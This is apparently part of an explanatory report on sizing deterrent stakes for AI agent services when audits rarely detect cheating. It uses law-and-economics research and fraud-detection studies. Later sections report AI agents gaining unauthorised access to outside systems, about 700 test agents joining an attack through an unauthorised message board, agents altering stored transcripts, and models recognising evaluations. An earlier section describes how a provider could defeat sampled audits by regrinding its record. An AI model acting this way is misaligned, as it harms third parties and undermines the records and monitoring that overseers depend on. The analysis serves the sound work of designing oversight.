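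A flat penalty, such as taking the whole stake for any detected defection, encourages agents to commit a few large offences rather than many small ones. Stigler observes that the chance of at least one conviction approaches certainty as a criminal keeps offending, so the criminal has a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums. If each defection has a 1 per cent chance of detection, an agent that makes $300 from a hundred small defections has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If it makes the same $300 from one large defection, the chance is 1 per cent.

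Once an agent has done enough to forfeit its whole stake and expects an audit to expose it, the bond no longer deters it from defecting again before the service stops it from working. Taking only a fraction of the stake each time leaves the agent something to lose, but Shang and colleagues showed that repeated forfeitures also shrink the later penalties.

### Checks that detect many kinds of offence

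The maximal-fine argument assumes that the authorities can reduce checks for one offence without changing the checks for any other. Shavell (1989), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, calls this "specific" enforcement and distinguishes it from "general" enforcement, in which the same effort detects many kinds of offence. A police officer beside a road, for example, may see people speeding, littering and running red lights. Shavell found that under general enforcement, penalties should be low for minor offences, rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful offences. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png published a closely related analysis in 1992.

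Suppose, for example, that one type of audit detects every kind of defection, that the possible gains range from $1 to $100, and that no agent can post more than $10,000. Deterring the $100 defection requires a detection probability of at least 1 per cent. At that rate, a penalty of $100 is enough to deter the $1 defection. If the service only had to deter the $1 defection, raising the penalty to $10,000 would allow it to audit one job in 10,000. But at that rate the expected penalty for the $100 defection would fall to $1. The service therefore still has to audit 1 per cent of jobs, even with the larger penalty for the $1 defection.

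The argument holds for risk-neutral agents, and its importance depends on the kind of audit. When EigenAI's verifiers repeat a job, comparing the outputs can expose either a cheaper model or a fabricated answer. Such a service could require a stake large enough for the worst defection and take only part of it for lesser ones. AgentCity's checks are more specialised. Its hash comparison detects a different output but not deliberate slowness, so reducing one kind of check need not weaken the others. A service that knows in advance which jobs offer large gains from defection can also audit those more often and set the rate for small jobs separately.

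### Reluctance to impose extreme penalties

Becker himself mentioned that judges and juries might refuse to convict if the punishment was very severe. He noted that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England had the death penalty for many less serious crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. A higher penalty then lowers the probability of punishment, so the two are no longer independent.

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, derived this effect from the rule that a court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, the probability of conviction falls. Suppose courts convict 80 per cent of the offenders they try when the fine is $1,000, but only 10 per cent when it is $5,000. The average fine per case drops from $800 to $500, so the larger fine deters less. Andreoni concluded that maximum penalties for every offence may encourage crime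 and that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

The agent's attitude to risk is irrelevant here because the reluctance comes from whoever imposes the penalty. A program that compares two files byte for byte will return the same result whether the stake is $10 or $10 million. Human reviewers and the outside adjudicators in Cochinescu's system may decide differently when the stake is larger.

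Larger stakes can also make detection less likely when software does the checking. A statistical test like the one in *API-TAIL* flags a provider when its score crosses a threshold. If the stakes are large, the people running the test have reason to choose a stricter threshold so that they wrongly flag fewer honest providers, but the test will then miss more dishonest ones. Doubling the stake while tightening the threshold may therefore not double the expected penalty.

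Larger fines can also cost more to collect, because people fight harder to avoid paying them. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, first assume that imposing a fine costs the same whatever its size. If pollution does $10,000 of harm, the chance of catching the polluter is 50 per cent and imposing a fine costs $3,000, the best fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the cost of imposing the fine. If that cost rises with the fine, for instance because offenders hide their assets, the best fine is lower than this formula gives. An operator cannot hide a stake that it has already locked up, but it can spend more on disputing the finding when the stake is larger.

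### The cost of deterring one more offence

Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1984 that, once the fine has reached its maximum, the authorities should check less often than they would need to in order to deter every offence that does more harm than good. Suppose the maximum fine is $10,000 and the offence does $1,000 of harm. A 10 per cent chance of punishment makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Reducing the chance to 9.9 per cent lowers the expected fine to $990, and the only new offenders are people who gain between $990 and $1,000. Each new offence does at most $10 more harm than good, while the authorities save money on enforcement.

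That calculation assumes that the cost of enforcement depends only on the probability of detection. If it also depends on how many offenders there are to catch and punish, deterring an offence can save money. Friedman (1993), in *Should the Characteristics of Victims and Criminals Count?*, restates a rule he published in 1981 that covers both cases:

*P* = *D* − *M*.

Here *P* is the best expected punishment, *D* is the damage done by the offence and *M* is the cost of deterring one more offence. The expected punishment should be less than the damage when *M* is positive and greater than the damage when *M* is negative.

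Friedman illustrates the second case with an offence that costs its victim $1,000. When the expected punishment is also $1,000, there are 100 offences a year, and enforcement costs $500 for each, or $50,000. Raising the expected punishment to $1,100 reduces the number of offences to 50 and the cost of enforcement to $27,500. The 50 deterred offences were worth between $1,000 and $1,100 each to the offenders, so preventing them loses at most $5,000 of net benefit and saves $22,500 in enforcement. Society is better off with an expected punishment above the damage, even though it deters offences that did slightly more good than harm.

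This rule also applies to bonds because disputes, such as a full challenge at EigenAI, are expensive, and deterring a defection avoids that cost. The saving may be especially large when many agents are copies of one another. If a thousand copies can each gain $3 by defecting, all of them will defect when the expected penalty is $2.90, and none will when it is $3.10. A small increase in the stake would therefore prevent a thousand defections and the resulting disputes, but any further increase would prevent no more. Under Friedman's rule, the penalty should then be just large enough to deter, which is the deterrence condition from the previous section.

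If one agent in a thousand had an unusual opportunity to gain $500 by defecting, deterring it at the same audit rate would require a stake more than 160 times as large. Unless the service can identify that agent in advance, it has to ask all thousand for the larger stake or audit all of them more often. Under Friedman's rule, deterring the agent is worthwhile only if the defection's harm exceeds its gain by more than the cost of preventing it.

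## How large bonds become when defection is rarely detected

A low detection probability makes the smallest deterrent stake very large. For a defection that gains an agent $1,000, which it keeps even if caught, the stake has to exceed the following amounts:

| Detection probability | Multiplier | Minimum stake | Cost of locking it up for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | $2,000 | $3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | $10,000 | $15 |
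| 0.01 | 100 | $100,000 | $153 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,534 |

The last column assumes that the money could have earned 8 per cent a year elsewhere. In the bottom row, an honest agent gives up more than $1,500 to assure its customers that it will not take $1,000.

A small change in the detection probability also has a larger effect on the minimum stake when detection is rare. A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the stake by $41, while a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it by $50,000.

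### One false step in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lim and Yong built an audit with a detection probability in this low range. It samples pieces of a provider's recorded computation. They tested it on Llama-2-70B, dividing the model's calculation into 163 pieces, two for each of its 80 layers plus three more. The audit always proves the first and last pieces, which tie the record to the customer's question and the provider's answer. It then picks three of the other 161 at random, so it has a 3 in 161 chance, or 1.86 per cent, of finding a single false piece among those 161.

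Lim and Yong calculate that the penalty must then exceed 53.7 times the gain if every job is audited, and 537 times if a tenth are audited. For a gain of $1,000, the penalty must exceed about $53,700 in the first case and $537,000 in the second.

A single false piece is hard to find because each proof covers only its own piece. A provider can falsify one piece and then continue correctly from the false result. Every later piece is then computed correctly from a wrong input, so its proof succeeds. Some proof systems use error-correcting codes to spread one error across many places, but this one does not. Making each proof more rigorous would not help, because the audit usually doesn't check the false piece.

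Sampling 20 pieces instead of three would raise the chance of detection to 12.4 per cent and lower the multiplier to about 8. If eight pieces were false, 20 samples would find at least one 66 per cent of the time, and the multiplier would be 1.5. Falsifying one piece saves little computing, so a provider that cheats to cut costs would probably have to falsify many and run a higher risk of detection, but one that wants to change the answer may need to falsify only one. Lim and Yong present their multiples as illustrations, not as a schedule of deposits.

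The figures also assume that the provider cannot influence the sample. If the software derives the sample from the provider's own record, the provider can alter the record and try again until the sample misses the false pieces. The detection probability is then practically zero, and no stake is large enough to deter defection. In a test on the much smaller model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, someone else must supply the randomness for the sample after the provider has fixed its record.

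Combining jobs to save money can also raise the penalty needed. Lim and Yong's method can prove twelve requests together much faster than separately, but all twelve share one random sample. If one false piece affected every request, the provider would gain twelve times over while facing a single 3 in 161 chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed 644 times the gain on one request.

### The ceiling set by wealth

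An operator can post as collateral only what it owns or can borrow. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the equivalent limit in accident law, where people are "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident creates $30,000 or $100,000 of liability, so liability above $30,000 does not deter them any further.

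If an operator can raise at most *W*, a stake can deter it only when *p* is greater than *g*/*W*. With $30,000 available and a gain of $1,000, the detection probability must be above 3.3 per cent. Below that, the service has to improve detection or reduce the gain, for example by giving the agent smaller jobs.

A bond larger than an operator's wealth keeps the operator out of the market, even if it would have been honest, whereas a fine that large fails to deter. Shavell raised the exclusion problem as an objection to minimum asset requirements. A chemical plant might cause millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring every owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude some who were willing to pay the $100,000.

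Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm a person might cause. Setting the requirement slightly below that harm admits some people whose participation is worthwhile, and the others it admits have almost enough at stake to behave well. This reasoning applies only partly to bonds, because people in Shavell's model become gradually less careful as their assets fall, while an agent whose bond is slightly too small may defect at every opportunity.

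Borrowing raises the ceiling only if the operator must repay the loan after a forfeiture. Otherwise the lender bears the loss, and the operator has no more reason to be honest than before. Shavell found a similar problem with liability insurance. Someone with $100,000 of assets who buys $500,000 of cover has about five times as much incentive to reduce risk if the insurer can observe the precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot observe them, the cover generally weakens the incentive. A lender that backs agents' stakes would likewise have to monitor the agents, which brings back some of the checking that a large stake was supposed to replace.

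### Why a bond saves less than a fine

Becker's argument for rare checks depends on penalties being cheap to raise, but a larger bond costs every honest agent more in capital. If 1,000 agents could each gain $1,000 by defecting, reducing the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the total bonds needed to deter them from $10 million to $100 million. At an annual capital cost of 8 per cent, the agents would pay an extra $7.2 million a year.

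Employers face a similar choice between bonds and monitoring. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why firms spend so much on monitoring workers. In their basic model, posting a bond is free, shirking is worth one unit to a worker, and the firm has a small chance *p* of noticing it even without monitoring. The firm does best by spending nothing on monitoring and demanding a bond of at least 1/*p*.

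In practice, firms rarely asked for bonds. They typically checked every expense claim instead of checking a few and imposing enormous penalties. In 1983, about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors.

Workers' lack of cash cannot fully explain this, because firms could still have taken whatever the workers had. Dickens and colleagues also considered the risk that a firm would falsely accuse a worker to keep the bond. Promising the forfeited money to charity would not remove that risk, because the firm could still threaten forfeiture to get harder work or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues concluded that the most plausible explanations were legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh penalties do to morale.

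These explanations may apply less to AI agents. A blockchain program can hold the stake, so the customer has no direct access to it, and an agent's operator may not react to a harsh contract as an employee would. However, anyone who can influence a finding of misconduct can still make threats. Every stake also carries a cost of capital, which the basic model leaves out.

### The cheapest mix of audits and stake

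Once capital has a cost, there is a detection probability at which audits and stakes together are cheapest. Let *r* be the yearly cost of capital, *T* the time for which a deal ties up the stake (in years) and *c* the cost of an audit. If every audited defection ends in forfeiture, the detection probability equals the audit rate. With the stake at its minimum of *g*/*p*, the cost per deal is

*rTg*/*p* + *cp*.

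The first term is the cost of capital, which falls as detection improves. The second is the cost of audits, which rises. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *c* = *rTg*/*p*², so the cheapest detection probability is

*p*\* = √(*rTg*/*c*).

In an example with invented figures, the gain from defecting is $10,000, capital costs 8 per cent a year, the stake is locked for seven days and an audit costs $50. The formula then gives a detection probability of about 0.55 and a stake of about $18,000.

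| Detection probability | Stake | Capital cost per deal | Audit cost per deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $15.34 | $50.00 | $65.34 |
| 0.55 | $18,200 | $27.90 | $27.50 | $55.40 |
| 0.25 | $40,000 | $61.37 | $12.50 | $73.87 |
| 0.05 | $200,000 | $306.85 | $2.50 | $309.35 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,534.25 | $0.50 | $1,534.75 |

Auditing every deal costs only about $10 more than the best policy, while auditing one in twenty costs more than five times as much. If the stake had to stay locked for more than 23 days, the formula would give an audit probability above 1, so the service should audit every deal.

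Rare checks make more sense for small, quick jobs. In the marketplace from the previous section, an agent could gain $3 by defecting, and an audit cost 50 cents. If each stake is locked for one day, the total cost is lowest at a detection probability of about 3.6 per cent. The stake is then $83, and the total cost is less than four cents a job.

The lowest possible cost also depends on how reliably audits recognise defection. If an audit of the $10,000 deal recognises only half of defections, each unit of detection costs twice as much. The best policy is then to audit 78 per cent of deals, for a detection probability of 0.39 and a stake of about $25,500, and the cost rises from $55 to $78. Faster audits would lower the cost. Releasing the stake after one day instead of seven would reduce it from $55 to $21, even though the best stake would rise to about $48,000. Paying interest on the stake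 would also help, since *r* is only the return that the operator gives up.

### When honest work stops paying

The cheapest mix may still cost more than an honest agent earns. If an agent normally earns $200 profit on the $10,000 deal, it can afford the $28 capital cost at a detection probability of 0.55 but not the $307 at 0.05. At the higher cost, honest agents would turn down the work, and the operators with the most reason to accept it would be those who expected to cheat undetected.

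In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent posts a fixed share of the business it handles as a stake and always loses it if it cheats. They found that a larger stake can make cheating more tempting when the agent handles a lot of business and the cost of holding the stake each period, as a share of the stake, exceeds the agent's discount rate (the rate at which it marks down future profits). In that case, a larger stake reduces the long-run value of honest work by more than it reduces the profit from cheating.

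Gatta and colleagues proved, for a simplified case in which reputation hardly changes from one period to the next, that raising the stake never makes an honest agent cheat. The proof assumes that the agent's fees always exceed the cost of holding its stake. They suggest that without this assumption, "over-staking" could lead more agents to cheat, but they leave the question to future work.

Imperfect detection makes over-staking more likely. In the standard simulation, an agent earns 6 cents on each dollar it handles but could take 70 cents by cheating, so cheating gains it an extra 64 cents. In one version, holding a dollar of stake costs 1 cent per period. If cheating always leads to forfeiture, a stake of 64 cents is enough to deter it, and holding that stake costs less than a cent. If the detection probability is 0.11, the stake must be about $5.80 for every dollar handled, and holding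 it costs about 5.8 cents, almost the whole fee. This calculation ignores the value of the agent's reputation, which would reduce the stake needed. The figures are based on simulation settings, not market data.

Large stakes can also reduce the quality of honest work. Agents in the model put effort into their work to build a reputation and attract more business. A larger stake raises their capital cost and makes that business less profitable, so they put in less effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

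### Raising the detection probability cheaply

A modest increase in checking can greatly reduce the required stake when detection is unlikely. Lim and Yong timed different audits of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Sampling five of the 45 pieces that the audit does not automatically prove took 277 seconds and gave an 11 per cent chance of finding a single false piece. Sampling ten took 325 seconds and raised the chance to 22 per cent. The extra 48 seconds would halve the required stake, although each time comes from a single run and some pieces take longer to prove than others. Proving all 45 took 1,256 seconds.

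Another approach is to have participants check each other and use a more expensive test to keep the checkers honest. In Shelby, a storage network designed by Aptos Labs and Jump Crypto, providers store pieces of customers' files and audit one another by asking for a small cryptographic proof that a provider still has a particular piece. The auditors report the results to a blockchain, where the majority decides whether the provider passed. The blockchain then selects a few of the reported passes at random and requires the auditor to produce the proof or forfeit money.

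Crystal, Goren and Kominers (2025), in *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY*, show that the audits between providers would fail on their own. Auditing costs money, and an auditor receives a reward for each pass it reports. In their model's only equilibrium without randomisation, providers store nothing, audit nobody, and report that everyone else passed. If the blockchain inspects a reported pass with probability *p*, a false report becomes unprofitable when the penalty exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times the reward. The same condition applies when detection reverses the gain from defecting.

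The blockchain would inspect an estimated one in 5,000 reported passes. The penalty must therefore be about 5,000 times the reward for a report, but that reward is only $0.0000005, so a quarter of a cent would be enough. The design assumes a penalty of at least about $1,000. Other providers also audit each stored piece about four times a month, at an estimated $0.0000001 per audit. A provider that stores nothing saves about $5 per terabyte each month but is likely to fail these audits and lose $30 of revenue. The frequent audits therefore protect the larger sums, and the low inspection rate applies only to tiny gains.

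An auditor that reports a pass without checking is harder to deter, because its report will usually be correct. Under the condition Crystal and colleagues derive, this auditor risks a penalty only if the provider's proof was faulty and the blockchain inspects that report. The penalty has to be about five cents if 1 per cent of proofs are faulty, but about $1,000 if one in two million is faulty. A more reliable network therefore needs a larger penalty to keep its auditors checking proofs.

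These results come from a model and rough estimates by Shelby's engineers, not from observations of how providers behave. Goren works on Shelby at Aptos Labs, and Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, an investor in Aptos. The proofs assume that any group of colluding providers makes up less than half of the network. Members of such a group would still store their data, because outsiders would outvote them, but they could save money by not auditing each other.

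The method uses few resources because a provider can prove that it has a file by sending about a kilobyte of data, which the blockchain can check without error. Auditing a language model by running it again takes roughly as much computation as the original job, so routine audits in a similar network for AI services would need far more resources.

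## Estimating how much misconduct goes undetected

A service cannot set a stake at *g*/*p* without an estimate of *p*, and its own records do not supply one. They list only the defections that it detected, and that number is the product of two unknowns:

detected defections = all defections × *p*.

Suppose 20 defections end in forfeiture in a month. There may have been 40 defections with a detection probability of 0.5, or 2,000 with a detection probability of 0.01. The smallest deterrent stake is twice the gain from defecting in the first case and 100 times the gain in the second. If forfeitures fall to ten the next month, either agents are defecting less or auditors are missing more defections.

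Statisticians call this an identification problem. More records of the same kind do not solve it, because they too reflect only the product of the misconduct rate and *p*. Every method of estimating *p* therefore uses some other information and an assumption that the records cannot confirm.

### Random audits

Auditors usually concentrate on suspicious cases, so the rate of cheating they find is a poor guide to the rate among everyone else. Auditing a random sample avoids this bias. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did this in its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which examined randomly chosen tax returns in detail. The IRS then scaled up the results to estimate total evasion in the country, known as the tax gap.

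A marketplace could do the same. Suppose it handles 100,000 jobs a month, audits 500 at random and finds defections in ten, or 2 per cent. That implies about 2,000 defections in the month. If 60 defections ended in forfeiture, *p* is about 3 per cent, but with only ten cases in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.2 per cent. Measuring rarer defections takes much larger samples, because even if the 500 audits had found none, there could have been some 600 that month.

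The calculation assumes that audits detect every defection they examine. This is close to true for EigenAI's byte-for-byte comparison, but not for a statistical test of a model's answers. If audits detect only half of the defections they examine, there were about 4,000 defections in the month and *p* is 1.5 per cent.

The IRS has had to estimate how much tax evasion its examiners miss. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) describes a 1976 study in which the agency re-examined some returns using information about the taxpayers that its examiners did not normally have. The second examination found considerable evasion that the first had missed. From this and other studies, the IRS calculated a multiplier for each type of income or deduction to scale up the evasion its examiners had found. The multipliers ranged from 1.0 to 3.28, so the IRS assumed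 that examiners had found only about 30 cents of each dollar evaded in the worst category.

### Estimating offending and detection together

Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) takes a different approach, which fits one equation for offending and another for detection to the same records. The 1991 study applies it to IRS examinations from 1982 and 1985. In that version, evasion depends on characteristics of the taxpayer, such as income, tax rate and ownership of a business. The share of evasion that the IRS detects depends on the complexity of the return and on the examiner. A return on which the examiner found nothing can arise in two ways:

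P(nothing found) = P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner misses it).

Differences between examiners help separate the two equations. If two examiners receive similar sets of tax returns and one finds twice as much evasion as the other, the difference must come from the examiners. But this comparison gives only their relative detection rates. They could be finding 90 and 45 per cent of the evasion, or 20 and 10 per cent.

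The estimate of the absolute level depends on the assumed mathematical form of the equations, and Feinstein gives an example of a form that makes the level impossible to recover. In effect, the method identifies the best examiners in the data, estimates their detection rate and measures everyone else against them. The estimated rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75 per cent to over 90 per cent across versions of the model.

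Feinstein estimated that the average examiner found about half of all evasion by value. The multiplier for converting detected evasion into total evasion was 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90 per cent confidence intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4. This gave an estimate of $47 billion in evasion by individuals who filed returns in 1982, very close to the IRS's estimate of $46.2 billion, which used its own multipliers. The agreement supports the multipliers, but both estimates scale up findings from the same examination programme, so any flaws in the programme affect both.

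A less reassuring result was that examiners seemed to find a smaller share of false deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners caught every false deduction and used a separate multiplier for hidden income, the overall multiplier for 1985 rose to 2.77.

The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that did not happen. That would be a poor assumption for the test in *API-TAIL*, which has a false-positive rate of up to 6.9 per cent. If only 2 per cent of providers cheated, most of the test's flags could be mistakes.

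Feinstein's 50 per cent is the detection rate for returns that the IRS had already chosen to examine, so an ordinary evader's risk of being caught is much lower. If the IRS examined one return in a hundred, it would find about half a cent of each dollar evaded.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for misconduct if two sources detect it separately. If one source finds *n*₁ cases, the other finds *n*₂ and *m* cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

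*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The formula treats the second list as a random sample of all cases. The share of that list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*₂, therefore estimates the share of all cases that the first source found, *n*₁/*N*.

Suppose a marketplace's automated test finds 40 defections in a month, customer complaints reveal 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30/12 = 100. Together the two sources found 58 different defections, so about 42 went undetected. With an overlap this small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

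The larger danger is that the two sources find the same kinds of case. Suppose there were 200 defections, 50 blatant and 150 subtle. The test found 30 blatant and 10 subtle cases, while complaints exposed 20 blatant and 10 subtle ones. Even if the two sources worked independently within each group, their expected overlap would be 12 blatant cases and less than one subtle case. The lists would look almost the same as before, and the formula would again give a total of about 100, half the true number.

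Other errors make the estimate too high. If the marketplace refunds customers as soon as its test finds a defection, they have no reason to complain, and the overlap shrinks. False accusations also inflate the estimate, because they lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap.

Searches by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate the problem of dependence. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same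 four incidents and no others as serious.

With three incidents on one list, four on the other and three on both, the formula gives a total of four, which would mean that none remained to be found. However, Anthropic already knew about all four when it began the wider search, and both searches relied on AI to find them. All four also occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. The wider search is good evidence that there were few other incidents of this kind, but weaker evidence about kinds that both searches would have missed.

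### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

A sudden increase in scrutiny can reveal misconduct that would normally stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the downfall of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large American public companies were Andersen clients in 2001, and all of them had to find new auditors after the Enron scandal broke that autumn. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for old problems, as did journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices.

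Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have changed their behaviour to prepare for the extra scrutiny.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. If a share *F* of companies in each group commits fraud, the share exposed is *F* among Andersen's former clients and *pF* among the others. Dividing the second figure by the first gives *p*, the normal detection rate. For example, if 9 per cent of former Andersen clients and 3 per cent of other companies were exposed, *p* would be one third.

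Dyck and colleagues made the comparison for four kinds of misconduct:

| Type of case | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

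Dyck and colleagues combined the types of misconduct in the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to uncover them. Their best estimate is that 33 per cent of misconduct is detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The multiplier is therefore about 3, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.1. Class actions alleged securities fraud at an average of 3.4 per cent of large companies at any time, which implies that about 10 per cent were committing it.

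The 33 per cent estimate assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed all fraud at former Andersen clients. If it exposed only 80 per cent, the best estimate would fall to about 27 per cent. Enron also made auditors and regulators more vigilant towards other companies, which would inflate the estimate of the normal detection rate. The 33 per cent is therefore an upper bound if former Andersen clients and other companies were equally prone to fraud.

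That condition is plausible because, between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. They had more debt and were concentrated in different industries, but excluding particular industries made little difference to the results.

Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio returned to 1. The ratio was 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for corrections to accounts. For class actions it was 0.63, which was not statistically different from 1 but was also not far from the original 0.47. The test therefore supports the best estimate more strongly than the figure for class actions.

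The estimate has changed over time. In a 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales put the detection rate at one quarter, which would mean a multiplier of 4. Detection also depends on company size. Among smaller companies, the estimated rate for class actions was 29 per cent instead of 47, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing them.

None of these rates measures the chance of being penalised. The cases are allegations that never reached a final verdict, and a company can correct its accounts without paying a fine. The multiplier for a bond would need to be based on the smaller number of cases that end in forfeiture.

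An AI service that keeps records could run a cleaner version of this experiment. It could choose some providers at random, re-run all their jobs from the previous month, and compare the results with what routine audits had found for the other providers. Random selection would make the two groups similar on average, and providers could not change their behaviour in response because the jobs would already be done. The method would still depend on the re-runs detecting nearly every defection.

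### Planting known violations

A service can also commit violations itself and count how many its checks catch. In a marketplace for AI models, testers could open a provider account, send some requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised and see how often the account loses its stake. The testers know how many violations they committed, so the result gives *p* directly, including attribution and enforcement. A test that stops when an auditor raises an alarm leaves out those last two steps.

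Suppose that 3 of 60 planted violations end in forfeiture. The estimated detection probability is then 5 per cent, and the multiplier, its reciprocal, is 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability runs from about 1 to 14 per cent. If the true probability were at the lower limit, the chance of catching three or more violations would be 2.5 per cent; at the upper limit, the chance of catching three or fewer would also be 2.5 per cent. The corresponding range for the multiplier is about 7 to 96, so the smallest stake that would deter a defection worth $3 could be anywhere from about $22 to $288.

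A larger test narrows the range. If the service caught 30 of 600, the estimate would still be 5 per cent, but the multiplier would lie between about 14 and 29. If it caught none of 60, the multiplier would be at least 17 and could be infinite.

These intervals assume that each planted violation is an independent trial. Suppose the 60 violations were 20 different ones, each repeated three times, and the checks caught one of them all three times and missed the rest. The result would still be 3 out of 60, but it would be only as informative as 1 out of 20, and the multiplier could be anywhere from 4 to about 790.

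The confidence interval also doesn't account for differences between planted and real violations. Planted ones may be easier to detect because testers choose kinds of cheating they already know about, which are often the kinds the checks were built to find. Auditors may also be more alert if they know a test is under way. But planted violations can be harder to detect if they are isolated, because a real cheat may repeat the same substitution thousands of times and leave a pattern or a series of angry customers.

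The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of violations. If 20 of the 60 were crude and 40 were subtle, and the service caught three crude ones and no subtle ones, its detection rate would be 15 per cent for crude violations and 5 per cent overall. The overall rate would be too high for a market where nearly all real cheating was subtle.

When testers use an AI agent to produce the violations, the agent may recognise the test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

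### Detection rates for frontier agents in 2026

Two investigations by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that detection rates for agents built on the most capable models are poorly known. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

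The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A stake based on the public evidence would probably have been too small. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it was not an independent test of the monitoring.

METR's other investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.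 These records did not capture all of the activity, and there were far too many for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

These figures cannot be turned into a detection probability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covered only those that had used the message board. It examined known cases closely and did not estimate how many other agents had broken the rules elsewhere.

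Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had made small-scale alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts. This figure has the same identification problem, since it counts only the alterations that the investigators noticed. Such alterations can affect every method that relies on stored records, including re-running old jobs, because an auditor who works from an altered record may count a defection as honest work.

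Detection rates may also be falling. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, so a service would have to repeat its planted tests whenever providers adopted a new model. If it planted 60 violations a month and models changed every two months, it would have at most 120 results for the current model. At a measured detection rate of 5 per cent, the multiplier could still be from about 9 to 54.

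## Cartels as a test of whether penalties match detection rates

Cartels are the best-studied real case of the problem a service faces when it sets a stake. A cartel is a group of independent firms that secretly agree on prices or share out customers instead of competing. The gains are large, and economists can estimate them by comparing the cartel's prices with those in a competitive period or market. Because the agreements are secret, authorities catch only some cartels. Fines are meant to deter them, and the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, made this an explicit aim of its 2006 guidelines on fines.

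In November 2026 the Commission fined three fragrance makers, Firmenich, Givaudan and International Flavors & Fragrances, a total of €471.9 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms* (2026), they had shared pricing and other sensitive information about their dealings with Unilever from March 2019 until March 2023, when inspectors arrived unannounced. Whether a fine that size deters collusion depends on how much the companies gained each year and how likely the Commission was to find out. Economists disagree about both for cartels in general.

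### Estimates of the yearly detection rate

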